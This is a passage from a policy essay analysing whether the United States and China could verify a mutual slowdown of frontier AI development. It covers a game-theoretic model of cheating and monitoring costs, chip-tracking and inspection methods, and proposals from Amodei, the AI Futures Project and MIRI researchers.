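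A 32 per cent chance of discovery deters a government that weighs the odds as the players in the game do, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. American or Chinese generals would surely want a higher chance of discovery, which would cost more.

Since growing compute shortens the window, an agreement could limit new chips as well as training. Beijing would probably resist a freeze on compute, because it would preserve the American lead in chips. But if China were allowed to match American compute while still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between such rivals could not begin at the baseline cost, but it could at half that cost.

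Cooperation would hold until month 25.5 if the agreement also required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and inspectors could confirm that it did, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries.

However, greater fear of catastrophe can weaken an agreement. The threat to restart deters cheating only if the leader would carry it out. Gan also tested the model with the much higher risks of the scenario it is based on, in which a full race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader facing that risk would rather let the rival go ahead than join the race, and the rival would know it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

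### What the model assumes

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development. The 81 per cent share for spillover follows from those inputs, and nobody has measured it.

Several simplifications in the model make cooperation look easier. The model fixes the window for discovering American cheating at 12 months. If growing compute shortened that window as well, and 12 months of secret progress gave the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation would end at month 12.4. Findings in the model are also always true and public, whereas in reality the United States and China disagree about whether China tested a nuclear weapon in 2020.

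In the game, any overtaking also counts as a strategic defeat, which makes cooperation look harder. In the same simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the halted leader but still lose the longer race after the leader restarted. If governments cared only about who finished first, they would have less to fear from a brief breakout.

The right terms make cooperation possible, but each government must also expect the other to cooperate. If each expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, even with a signed treaty and affordable monitoring, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

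### What inspectors could check

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so chips are the natural thing to count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven would send inspectors to data centres. The work falls into three parts:

- **Watching declared data centres.** Inspectors would compare the chips with the owner's inventory, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure electricity use and network traffic. They could have a developer rerun part of a declared training run to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, the operator could switch the chips off, and inspectors could easily confirm that.
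- **Following new chips.** The supply chain has few links. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. China's effort to build its own supply chain would add Chinese factories to the list of places to inspect.
- **Finding hidden chips.** Investigators would combine satellite images, electricity records, sales documents, intelligence and whistleblowers.

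Hidden chips are the weak point of such an agreement. Using public sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the buildings for only about 15 per cent. Its search covered only large sites, and governments could find more. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to a few million chips have no known owner.

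Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, that many chips would need about four years to match the estimated 5 × 10^26 operations used to train xAI's Grok 4, but only three days to perform 10^24 operations. An agreement that capped training near the 2025 frontier would therefore be much easier to police from space than one with a far lower limit. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a safe limit would probably have to fall over time, towards levels that data centres too small for satellites to spot reliably could reach quickly.

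Limits on research would be even harder to check, since an idea for a better algorithm doesn't show up in electricity use. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, employment records and whistleblowers. They would learn much less this way in China, which could prosecute whistleblowers for revealing state secrets to foreign inspectors.

### The problem of secrets

A data centre can hold an AI model's parameters, the methods that produced it, customers' records and military work. A complete list of data centres would also help an enemy choose targets. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a country. The monitoring costs in Gan's model include only resources, not this danger. For Beijing and Washington, the danger might matter more.

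Engineers are working on ways to check compliance more fully while exposing less confidential information. Cryptographic methods could prove that a training run followed the rules without revealing the model. Devices could measure a data centre's power use and network traffic without reading its data. These tools would make physical inspections less frequent, but governments would need to test them thoroughly before relying on them.

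Monitoring features inside the chips raise a separate difficulty, because American companies design the best chips. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches, which could disable chips used to break the rules. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch" in exported technology, according to a Reuters report cited by Hajdari. Beijing is very unlikely to install a kill switch voluntarily. External devices that engineers from both countries could take apart and examine seem much more acceptable.

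### From a letter to a treaty

The July 2026 letter makes the smallest request. Its signatories, 1,224 according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, want tools for slowing AI research but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. In Gan's model, this means cheaper monitoring and a faster response. Governments would need both before they could safely sign a stronger agreement.

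Amodei has proposed a sequence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators much the same access as its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
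3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei argued that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. His November proposal for American legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block dangerous models. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

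The gain in time would be modest. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, an analysis for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months.

A national waiting period could backfire if the other country kept racing. Gan simulated a similar rule, under which a leader's researchers could use only older models. The rule cut the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 68 per cent but raised the worldwide risk from 80 to 87 per cent, because it let a less careful follower catch up when models were most dangerous. These figures depend on the assumption that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. Still, they are a reason to start Amodei's third step early.

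*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, centres on an agreement between Washington and Beijing. In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They declare their compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and allow training only in audited clusters. Development continues slowly until 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and then stops for five years. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries move forward together.

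In Gan's model, cooperation ends after 18.9 months at the baseline cost. To last five years, Plan A would therefore need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute, or both. Plan A also requires companies to open up their research. That would make secret work easier to notice, but it would also speed up knowledge spillover, letting a follower catch up sooner.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make compute visible to both governments, but not how they would make decisions together. American and Chinese inspectors might agree on every chip in a data centre and still disagree about whether its next model was safe to train. If each government had a veto, a disagreement could stop progress indefinitely or give one of them an excuse to leave the agreement.

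Other critics compared the plan's chip registry to a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison and says the registry is meant to make the deal "trustless", so that neither country could cheat even if it wanted to. That is too optimistic, because a country might hide some chips, but the rules would mostly affect owners of expensive equipment, not ordinary computer users.

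The strictest plan is a draft treaty from researchers at MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They would be the first members of its executive council. The coalition would sort training runs by the total number of operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
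|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The ban would cover models well behind today's frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the limit of 10^24. Existing models would remain in use, but nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit.

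Scher and colleagues also plan the treaty in stages. Governments would locate existing chips and gather them at monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Later, monitoring features in the chips could allow fewer inspections and more uses of the chips. Coalition members would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, press other countries to join, and disrupt dangerous projects outside the coalition if necessary.

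The draft treats China and the United States as equals, which meets one of Beijing's main conditions, and it openly gives up the American lead. It asks both countries for more than either has offered. The researchers acknowledge that inspections might expose sensitive information and that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

### Would China follow?

Opponents of a slowdown argue that China would not join, or would join and cheat. In July 2026, Hajdari found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down, and noted that a country catching up rarely volunteers to stop. If China joined but secretly kept training models, the United States might discover it only after losing its lead.

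China's reaction to Amodei's September essay seems to support this view. Chinese officials dismissed his proposed AI slowdown as a Cold War script (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). But Amodei had combined the proposal with requests that Washington stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. He also warned in the essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). Beijing's rejection of a plan that would have kept China behind is poor evidence of how it would respond to an equal one.

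Advocates of verification reply that an agreement does not have to rest on trust. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites the role of verification in nuclear agreements. Verification does more to address the fear of cheating than the fear that China would never sign, and it is only as reliable as the search for hidden chips.

Some researchers think the two countries already agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 Chinese and American policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Agreement was strongest on topics such as openness with users and the reliability of AI systems. These are good subjects for talks and common standards, but agreement on them is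 weak evidence of whether either government would let foreigners into a data centre. The documents also date from before mid-2024, and American policy has changed since.

Lifland would have the United States move first by pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing the race. This might work in an assurance game, because visible restraint would make Beijing more confident that Washington would keep its word, but in a prisoner's dilemma China would use the time to catch up.

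The size of a country's lead limits how long it can pause alone. In Gan's model, the leader can pause for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The benefit of doing so depends mostly on whether the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other's AI. If it can, a 12-month pause spent on safety research lowers the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. If it cannot, the chance falls only from 99 to 94 per cent, because the follower's less careful project continues.

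According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei instead thinks that the United States' lead gives it time to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways of slowing China down. He supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls target, adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time, while halving knowledge spillover adds 2.9 months. If these estimates are even roughly right, better security at American laboratories would delay China more than tighter chip controls would, and it would give Beijing less to object to.

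The two governments could also prepare ways to verify compliance before they agree on any limit. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US-China AI Dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI and prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress wants the same talks to define urgent safety concerns and explore shared research. Engineers from both countries could, for example, test monitoring devices on a small cluster that neither country needed to keep secret. Such a trial would be inexpensive and would measure the cost of monitoring, which is one of the guesses in Gan's model.
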